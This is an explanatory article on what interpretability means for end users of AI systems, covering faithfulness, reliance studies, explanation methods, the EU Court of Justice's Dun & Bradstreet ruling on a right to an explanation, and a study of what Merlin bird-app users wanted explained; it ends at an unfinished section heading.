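# Interpretability for the end users of AI systems: what is required and what current techniques can deliver

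## What it means for a model to be interpretable to its users

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how an AI model arrives at its outputs. This is hard for the most widely used systems, because a neural network turns a photograph or a question into an answer through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, none of which has a label a person could read. Some researchers use "interpretability" only for models simple enough to read directly, and "explainability" when a second method has to account for a model too complex to read. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Explainability of Large Language Models* and note that many authors use the two words interchangeably.

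Much interpretability research serves engineers. End users, who use an AI system's output but did not build the system, usually see something less detailed, such as a highlighted image, a paragraph of justification, or a percentage. Whether this helps them depends on what they want it for.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model. The loan officer is the end user, and she must decide whether to trust the model's recommendation. The applicant is an affected person, meaning someone the bank uses the system to make a decision about, whether or not he uses it himself. He wants grounds on which to contest a refusal (European data protection law gives him some right to them), or at least to know what to change before he applies again. The bank's developers want to find faults in the model or its training data, and an auditor wants to know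 whether the model meets a rule over thousands of applications. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make the same distinctions between builders, regulators and end users, and conclude that no single explanation will suit them all.

End users also want to do more than decide whether to trust a model. An officer who sees that the model has misread an income figure can correct the error. Others want to learn from the system, for example when software teaches translation by explaining its choices.

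An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved his loan if he had less existing debt. This helps him plan, but he learns little about whether the model also used information it should have ignored. Phillips and colleagues point out that a company can give such explanations without revealing how its system works.

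### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what in the model's computation produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two and argued that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, she may be worse off than if she had no explanation.

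An explanation can seem plausible to a user without being faithful to the model. Suppose a bird identification app was trained on photographs in which nearly every duck is on a lake, and it learned to answer "duck" whenever there is water behind a bird. A user photographs a duck on a pond, and the app answers "duck" and highlights the beak. The answer is right, and a birdwatcher would also look at the beak, but the explanation is false because the same duck on a lawn would have got a different answer. The user then photographs a gull on the same pond, and the app again answers "duck" and highlights the beak. If she does not know gulls, the highlight gives her a reason to accept the mistake. A faithful explanation would have highlighted the water, which would have warned her that the answer was based on the background.

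Editing the photograph exposes the false explanation, because painting out the beak leaves the answer unchanged while painting out the water changes it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this family of tests, called erasure. In these tests, removing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest should change the output, and removing the lowest-ranked parts should not. The tests treat the parts as contributing independently, which they often do not in real models. But nobody has to judge whether the highlight looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on this because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

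They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so the two will diverge on some inputs. They therefore want faithfulness judged by degree, for a particular method, model and kind of input.

### From satisfaction to appropriate reliance

Asking users what they think of an explanation is the easiest way to evaluate it, but their opinions are a poor guide to whether it helps them spot errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot, some right and some wrong. When an answer came with an explanation but no source links, participants rated the quality of its justification at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was correct and 5.51 if it was wrong.

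User ratings also don't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed people about how they recognise fake product reviews, then had a language model write explanations around those cues. In a comparison, 166 participants rated these explanations higher than highlighted words on satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. That was the aim, and Naveed and colleagues say they prefer explanations that fit people's own reasoning over ones that expose the model's internals. But an explanation built from cues that users already believe in can appeal to them even if the classifier doesn't use those cues, so its faithfulness has to be checked separately.

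Appropriate reliance is a better measure. It means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts a wrong output over-relies, and someone who rejects a right one under-relies. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measure this through behaviour, and they warn that trust and confidence ratings do not reveal it: people can put high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Most of the experiments have participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again, which allows researchers to compute two rates:

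- relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right
- relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong

A person who follows every piece of advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Overall accuracy can hide this if the AI is usually right.

Early experiments reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was far better at the task than the people were. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people alone got 51.1% right, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI and its explanations 74.6%. Under those conditions, anything that makes people defer more to the AI will raise their score, and using the AI alone would produce a higher score still.

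Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good: judging whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some participants saw the model's recommendation with a confidence score, and others saw an explanation as well. On the beer reviews, unassisted people scored 82% and the model 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted scored 88%. The average barely changed because explanations raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. The LSAT questions showed the same pattern, but on the book reviews, explanations helped people when the model was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy for a person to see.

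In the LSAT task, one of the researchers wrote the explanations because no software of the time could produce decent ones for such questions. Each answer option, including the wrong ones, had a supporting argument. These arguments contained no information about the model's computation, but people deferred to them anyway. In the review tasks, more participants rated the human-picked highlights as useful than the machine-picked ones (53% against 38% for beer reviews), but accuracy did not improve significantly.

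Those were short tasks for paid crowd workers, with models that are weak by today's standards, but the pattern has persisted with newer technology. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers started high because the questions were chosen to be hard.) In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from a system that was right three times in four. Explanations made people more accurate because they followed the advice more often, but did not help them detect its errors.

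Explanations can do better than this. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. In its example, a user who is told only that a maze has a way out has to believe the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it in seconds. The paper tabulates 29 published experiments, five of which used explanations that allowed such a check. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. Fok and Weld could not credit the explanation with such a result in any of the other 24. For most tasks, including predicting reoffending, no explanation makes the answer easy to check.

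Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decision-making. This is defensible for a person who only wants to know whether one answer is right. Jacovi and Goldberg had already imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users could judge its answers well, even though every explanation would be false. But the refused loan applicant has no path to trace and wants to know what counted against him. An unfaithful explanation is worthless to him, however sensible it sounds. Explanations therefore need separate tests for faithfulness and for how well they help users judge answers.

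### The techniques that recur

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that was not built to be explained. A model is interpretable by design if its output must pass through steps that a person can read, as in a short decision tree. Models of the second kind are often safer, but according to Jacovi and Goldberg, developers who call a model "inherently interpretable" still have to prove it. Researchers once assumed that attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh the words of its input against each other, could be read as an explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on this assumption.

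The commonest post hoc method is feature attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In its simplest form:

score of part *i* = output for the full input − output with part *i* removed

If a model gives "duck" a probability of 0.9 for the whole photograph and 0.3 with the water painted out, the water scores 0.6, the drop in probability. Drawing the scores over the image makes a heatmap. Practical methods are more elaborate and often only approximate the scores, which can make them unfaithful to the model.

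Other methods look inside the model. Its activations are the numbers that it computes internally while processing an input, typically thousands at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off them. It multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b  
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

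A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. To get the weights, researchers run the model on many labeled inputs, such as photographs with and without water, record the activations, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. The finished probe takes almost no compute to run. It shows that the activations contain information about water, but not that the model used this information to answer "duck". To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

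A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list. It is a second neural network, which rewrites the activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary of features:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a dictionary entry, a fixed pattern of activations, and each *f* is the strength of that entry for the current input. Training rewards the network for rebuilding the original activations accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. An entry may then respond to one recognisable thing, such as water. The entries have no labels at first, so a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and proposes a label, which may be wrong. The rebuilt activations only approximate the originals, so the dictionary leaves out part of what the model computed.

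Language models can also write explanations for their own answers without any extra tools, sometimes as a reasoning trace before the answer. Kim and colleagues note that these explanations give reasons why the answer is correct but don't necessarily describe how the model reached it.

### Five tests for an explanation

An explanation meant for users has to answer to five tests, and it can pass one and fail the next.

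| Test | Evidence that would settle it | Nearest NIST principle |
|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | Altering what the explanation names alters the output; altering the rest does not | Explanation accuracy |
| Can a layperson understand it? | People without training can say correctly what it means | Meaningful |
| Does it improve the user's judgement? | Users accept more right outputs and reject more wrong ones than they do without it | Knowledge limits, in part |
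| Can the user act on it? | It lets the user contest, correct or redo something | None |
| Can it run in a product? | It works on a production model at acceptable cost and delay, with a known error rate | None |

A technique is ready for deployment when it meets the last of these and someone has also shown that it helps real users.

The first of NIST's four principles, "explanation", requires only that a system give some evidence or reasons for its outputs, whatever their quality. "Meaningful" requires that the intended audience understand them, and "explanation accuracy" that they correctly reflect how the system produced the output. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that these two are in tension, because a detailed account may be accurate but lose lay readers, while a short one that everybody follows leaves out most of the process. "Knowledge limits" requires that a system operate only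 within the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough. Their example is also a bird classifier, which should decline to name a species when the user submits a picture of an apple or of a bird too blurred to identify. Such a refusal can protect the user's judgement without explaining how the model recognises birds. The principles don't cover how people use a system once it is deployed, so they have no counterpart to the last two tests.

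## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The customer, identified only as CK in the judgment, wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached this result. The dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February, the court ruled that she had a right to an explanation and described what would count as one.

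### How the case reached the Court

CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". People have a right to this information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, when a company makes automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that anything more was a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from the company's statement how it had arrived at her score.

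That decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, concluded that the company had already done enough, even though it had told CK nothing more since losing. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court. To enforce the decision, the court had to know what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her, so it appointed an expert. The expert listed the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

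The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was contrary to the facts, so the explanation was probably not faithful. CK had reason to suspect this only because a good score did not fit with a refusal. If the company had disclosed a poor score with the same claim about equal weighting, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

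The Vienna court sent the CJEU six questions, which the judges answered in two groups. They first considered how much a company has to explain, and then what happens if the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data.

### What the Court requires

The CJEU held that a person in CK's position can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them, but a press release is not binding. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse it from explaining.

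Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges reasoned that the right to an explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest certain automated decisions. CK could hardly contest a decision if she did not understand the reasons for it.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The wording is permissive, so other forms of explanation may also qualify, and a counterfactual may not always be enough.

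The ruling therefore requires an explanation that is faithful and understandable to a layperson. Because of the words "actually applied", if the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one the company described, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real result. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list, and CK did not gain a general right to check the company's account against other people's scores.

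A data protection authority or a court may be able to check it for her. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or third parties' data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. Review by an authority or court helps only people whose cases get that far. The CJEU left CK's own dispute for the Vienna court to decide.

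### Which decisions come with a right to an explanation

CK's right comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets people ask for information about the logic, significance and likely consequences of automated decisions about them. It is tied to Article 22, which covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

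A lender might reply that its own staff make the decision and the credit agency only supplies a score. The CJEU addressed this argument in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), named after a German credit agency. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, explains that the score can count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

A newer law sets a lower threshold for loans. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a human review. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and its rules apply from 20 November 2026.

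Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on output from certain "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, and she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring. Article 13 also concerns understanding a system's output, but it requires the developer to inform the organisation using the system, not the person affected.

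The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay applies to Article 13, but it is less clear whether it also applies to Article 86, which grants a right to individuals and sets no requirement for the system.

The United States has no general right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a narrower duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, which require lenders that refuse credit to give specific reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars stating that lenders could not use the complexity of their models as an excuse for not explaining a refusal.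 The Bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions more generally from 1 January 2027.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the affected person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | The logic, significance and consequences; in many cases human intervention and a chance to contest |
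| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessments involving automated processing | A clear explanation, human intervention and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, if no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems | Nothing directly; the developer informs the organisation using the system |
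| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit and other adverse credit decisions | Specific reasons |

These laws apply when an organisation makes a decision about a person, so they don't give people a right to an explanation of an ordinary chatbot answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit may rely heavily on the answer, but nobody has made a decision about her. If her landlord used the same chatbot to reject rental applicants, those applicants might have a right to an explanation. Most end users of language models therefore depend on whatever explanations the companies providing the models choose to offer.

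### A credit score small enough to check

The legal texts leave open what an explanation should look like. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who reaches 400:

S = 300 + 40 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 60 × missed payments + 10 × years at current address

An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has one missed payment on record and has lived at her address for three years. She scores 300 + 80 − 60 + 30 = 350, and the bank refuses her.

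The bank could send her a counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Here are two:

- With no missed payment, the applicant would have scored 410.
- With an income of €3,250 a month, she would have scored 400.

Both counterfactuals are true, but they are useful for different things. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name. The first counterfactual shows her that correcting the record would reverse the refusal. The second gives her a target for her income but doesn't mention missed payments. The bank chooses which one to send, and if it sends the second, she might never discover the mistake.

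It could instead send a feature attribution, which compares her with a reference applicant. If the reference applicant earns €2,500, has no missed payments and has lived at one address for five years, he scores 450. For a formula like this one, each factor's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two applicants:

- income: 40 × (2 − 2.5) = −20
- missed payments: −60 × (1 − 0) = −60
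- years at address: 10 × (3 − 5) = −20

The contributions add up to −100, the difference between 350 and 450. The applicant can now see every factor, including her short time at her address, which she might object to. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and she could argue that an address is none of these. But she cannot tell from the −20 for income how much more she would need to earn.

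The numbers also depend on the reference applicant. If the bank had compared her with someone who had also missed one payment, her missed payment would have contributed 0. The formula and her score would be the same, but the explanation would have left out the most important reason for the refusal.

| What the bank sends | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| The data it holds about her | Correct a wrong entry, without knowing whether it mattered |
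| "With no missed payment: 410" | Show that correcting a wrong entry reverses the decision |
| "With an income of €3,250: 400" | Plan a new application |
| Contributions of −20, −60 and −20 | Dispute a recorded value, or argue that a factor should not count |
| The formula and the pass mark | Recalculate her score and challenge any of the weights |

For this bank, the formula would be the most useful explanation. The CJEU objected to complex formulas, and many people could follow this one with a little help. Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, although they value simplicity mainly because it helps their own staff.

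### When the model is a neural network

In the formula, a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by 60 points. In a neural network it has no fixed effect, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. This matters to the question of whether a company must explain individual results or only disclose the general weights of its factors, on which European courts and lawyers had disagreed before the ruling in CK's case. Górski describes a decision in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only the general weights. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU's Advocate General, who advises the judges, wanted the reasons for the individual result as well. An applicant could work out those reasons from the weights in the bank's formula, but not from the general importance of each factor in a neural network, which may rely mostly on income overall even when her credit history decides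 her case.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a network that behaves in the same way, except that it takes off another 40 points if someone earns less than €2,250 and has a missed payment. The applicant's score falls to 310. It is no longer obvious how to divide the 140-point gap between her and the reference applicant among the factors, because the extra penalty applies only when low income and a missed payment occur together.

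A popular method called SHAP solves this with an idea from game theory, the Shapley value. It changes the reference applicant into the real one, one factor at a time, and records how the score moves. If income changes first, it costs 20 points, and the missed payment then costs 100. If the missed payment changes first, it costs 60 points, and the lower income then costs another 60. SHAP averages over all possible orders:

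- income: (−20 − 60) / 2 = −40
- missed payments: (−100 − 60) / 2 = −80
- years at address: −20 in every order

These add up to −140, as they should, but they do not show the applicant that the bank penalises the combination, which may be what she would most want to dispute. The two counterfactuals would not help her either. Without the missed payment she would still score 410, and with an income of €3,250 she would still score 400, so she would get the same two sentences from the network as from the formula.

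SHAP also needs much more computation as the number of factors grows. Three factors have eight possible combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so the software usually estimates the averages or takes shortcuts that depend on the type of model. Some combinations describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years at one address. The model's output for such a person can still affect the explanation of a real applicant's score.

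Counterfactuals are easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed application and see whether the decision changes. Finding a good one is harder and requires a software search. Wachter and colleagues wanted the closest application that would have succeeded, but most search methods only find one that is fairly close. Somebody also has to define "close", for example by deciding how many euros of income equal one missed payment. Even a correct counterfactual may describe a change the applicant can't make. In Górski's example, a refused applicant learns that the bank would have accepted him if he were younger, which might give him grounds for a discrimination claim.

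### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Several papers from 2026 argue that explanations of this kind will do little for people like CK. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed the academic literature meant to connect explainable AI with the law, and most of it fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' summary of their review.

That criticism concerns research papers and leaves open whether a court would accept a particular explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) comes closer to answering this by showing legal scholars the output of current explanation methods for a credit decision. The scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study appeared shortly before the CJEU's ruling, which gave companies at least one format to try.

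A more basic objection comes from Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They ask what a refused applicant could prove with an explanation, and their answer is very little. They start by defining a wrong decision. A bank cannot know whether a particular person will repay, so it has to lend on probabilities:

correct decision: lend if p(x) > τ  
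actual decision: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here *x* is the applicant's true data, *p*(*x*) is the real probability that someone with these data repays, and τ is the lowest probability the bank will accept. The bank has only the data on file, x̃, and the model's estimate, p̂. Its decision is wrong by its own standards if the two lines give different answers.

Under the bank's original formula, the applicant would have got the loan with an income of €3,250, but with €3,240 she would have scored 399.6 and been refused. She might say that a bank should treat two such similar people alike. If she is right, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been granting the loan to the other person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this for counterfactuals in general. If similar people do deserve the same decision, a counterfactual shows that there is an error somewhere among the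 similar cases, but the applicant's own refusal may still be right.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME makes small changes to an application, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them. An applicant might learn from it that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which sounds absurd. Under certain conditions, such an explanation shows that the model's probability is wrong for someone similar to her, but the error may be too small to change anyone's decision. Anchors looks for a few facts that are enough to fix the model's decision in nearly all similar cases. If these conflict with what a person considers sufficient reason for the opposite decision, the model may decide a similar case wrongly. The theorems do not cover SHAP. The paper discusses a variant of it only in a footnote, and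 rejects it because it relies on the model's output for applicants very different from the one who wants an explanation.

All of this assumes the applicant's intuition is correct, which it may not be. For example, a bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to change its mind:

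- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that an entry is false, and the model gives a different decision when someone corrects it.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The bank trains, say, ten models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. If six refuse the applicant and four accept her, at least four of the ten must be wrong about her, whatever the right answer is. This suggests that a model built in this way has at least a 40% chance of being wrong in her case.
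- **Evidence the model did not consider.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce her earlier drafts.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to such evidence, since its right to express a view could include submitting new facts, and its right to an explanation could include trying out changed inputs. The CJEU has not interpreted these rights this broadly. They also acknowledge that training extra models and reviewing submissions would cost companies money, and that letting people query a model could expose proprietary information.

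Their theorems are convincing, but explanations are closer to useful evidence than their title suggests. "With no missed payment: 410" is half of the evidence in the first item on their list, and the applicant's bank statements could supply the other half. But she cannot choose which changed inputs to test. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes "counterfactual interrogation rights", which would let people run such tests and use the results in an appeal, without requiring the company to disclose how its model works internally. This would be technically simple for a bank that already runs the model, although it would have to limit the number of queries so that nobody could reconstruct the model from the answers.

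A refused applicant may not need proof. Under Article 22 she can ask for a person to intervene, and an odd explanation may be enough reason for that person to review the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error on a similar case can be a starting point, but they consider it a weak one because most models make errors somewhere.

### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that people cannot use technical explanations even when they are accurate. Developers created the explanation methods to find faults in their models, and companies now pass the results to consumers. He calls this a "regulatory fiction", because the company formally complies with the law while the consumer learns nothing she can act on. In studies he cites, including his own, lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of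 Contestability* (2026) mentions a related criticism by other philosophers, that interpreting explanations of algorithms takes statistical and specialist knowledge that laypeople may not have.

Górski wants companies to justify their decisions instead, as judges do. A judge sets out the facts, the relevant law and an argument from them to her ruling, and nobody expects her to describe what her neurons were doing. If she relied on an expert witness, she cannot simply report that the expert decided. In Górski's view, a bank that buys a credit score should likewise state the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument that the applicant can answer. He thinks language models could eventually draft such justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts.

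A letter like this would be easier to answer than a list of contributions, but it could misstate why the model made its decision. Suppose the bank's network refuses someone because of her neighbourhood, and the letter cites her missed payment and the bank's lending policy. The payment and policy are real and the argument is sound, so the letter meets Górski's description of a justification, but the applicant would never find out about the neighbourhood. Judges can mislead in this way too, though a bank can check the letter by rerunning its model with different facts, which nobody can do with a judge. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" seems to rule such a letter out.

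An explanation also doesn't have to be technical to be true. A post on the Cardiff University blog, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2*, gives the example of a stalled car. The driver can truthfully explain that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch, although he leaves out nearly all of the mechanics. "We refused you mainly because of a missed payment in our records" is just as simple, and it may be just as true. Górski's evidence that people can't use technical explanations comes largely from lawyers looking at raw output, so we can't infer much from it about how well a refused applicant could use a plain sentence.

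Górski still expects staff to use the technical methods to find out what the model did, and then to put the results into a form the applicant can act on. A bank that followed this advice could also test its letter before sending it. If the letter gives the missed payment as the deciding reason, someone can remove it from the application and run the model again, and if the model still rejects the application, the letter is wrong.

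## A bird identification app and what its users wanted explained

Merlin, an app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. CK's right to an explanation does not extend to users when the app misidentifies a bird, so they get only the explanations its developers choose to build. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) asked Merlin users what explanations they would want.

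### Twenty birdwatchers and four mock-ups

Earlier studies of what end users want explained had mostly used hypothetical or prototype systems, often medical ones. Merlin, by contrast, was a free product with over a million downloads, and its users ranged from complete beginners to ornithologists. Bird photographs are also a common test for explanation methods, partly because researchers can make the task harder by choosing species that look more alike (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024).

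In July and August 2022, Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users by video for about an hour each. They chose people to cover every combination of low, medium and high knowledge of birds and of AI, with one to three people in each. All but one used the app at least once a week.

The interviewers asked what the participants wanted to know about the app, and then showed them three identifications that Merlin had really made. It had named an evening grosbeak correctly. It had called a marsh wren a house wren, which an experienced birder might also do. The third answer, a ruby-throated hummingbird, was a mistake that no person would make. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they designed mock-up explanations in four formats:

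- A **heatmap** highlighted the regions of the photo that counted as evidence for the species.
- **Similar examples** were photos of that species from the training data that most resembled the user's photo.
- **Named concepts** were features such as "long beak", each with a number for how much it counted for or against the species.
- **Prototypes** were parts of training photos, matched to boxes drawn on the user's photo.

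They told the participants that none of this showed how Merlin actually identifies birds.

### Which formats they liked, and what for

Fourteen of the 20 participants picked prototypes as their favourite. Birders teach each other by pointing at parts of a bird, and the boxes similarly marked parts of the bird in the user's own photo. Participants liked named concepts for similar reasons, but several found "white body" too general, since a birder would talk about the rump or the wingbars. The numbers put some people off, and even a participant who worked with AI asked whether 1.7 was good.

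Some participants found the heatmaps intuitive, but half called them too coarse, and a common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird." Everyone understood the similar examples, but many saw little use for them because Merlin already displayed photos of each species it named. Participants understood that the mock-up's examples depended on the photo the user had taken, while Merlin's photos were the same for every user. A few still preferred Merlin's photos because they were better pictures.

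The most popular use for explanations was learning to identify birds without the app, which 14 people mentioned, including some of the most experienced birders. Seven wanted to judge whether an identification was right. Four wanted to take better photos or recordings. One of them already picked side views and raised the contrast before uploading a picture, having noticed that Merlin did better with such pictures. Three people, all with a strong AI background, wanted to send corrections to the developers, for example by tapping a box and reporting that it contained part of a tree.

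In a survey, participants said they were curious about nearly everything, from the training data to the reasons for a particular answer. But most told interviewers they would make very little effort to find out. The exceptions were three people who developed AI systems and three who were unusually keen on birds. One beginner preferred not to know, so as not to "ruin the mystique". Participants who knew little about AI tended to find the concept scores overwhelming, while some of the AI experts wanted more numbers.

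Two participants who knew about explanation research asked whether the explanations would be faithful. One said that showing similar examples would be "cheating interpretability" unless the model identified birds by grouping similar photos. Two others worried that learners might believe explanations that were convincing but wrong.

### How a prototype explanation works

The prototype mock-ups imitated a kind of model that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, called ProtoPNet. It begins as an ordinary image network, which divides a photo into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each cell with a few hundred numbers. ProtoPNet then compares every cell with its prototypes, which are stored descriptions of bird parts, ten for each of 200 species. For each prototype, it finds the closest cell and turns the distance *d* into a similarity score:

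similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The species with the highest weighted sum of similarities wins:

score for a species = w₁ × similarity₁ + w₂ × similarity₂ + …

In one example from the paper, a photo of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head, which correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. With these starting weights and only these two prototypes, the clay-colored sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23, and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

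During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photo of the same species, so there is always a picture to show the user. The model is interpretable by design, and the matches in its explanation are comparisons it actually made.

But *d* is a distance between activations, and two patches can be close for reasons that aren't visible in the pictures. A user who sees two matched wings cannot tell whether the model responded to the color, the stripes or the shape. Some of the Merlin users complained about this in the mock-ups, and one suggested adding a description in words. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a second method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes, which are themselves meant to be explanations.

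### What people could do with real explanations

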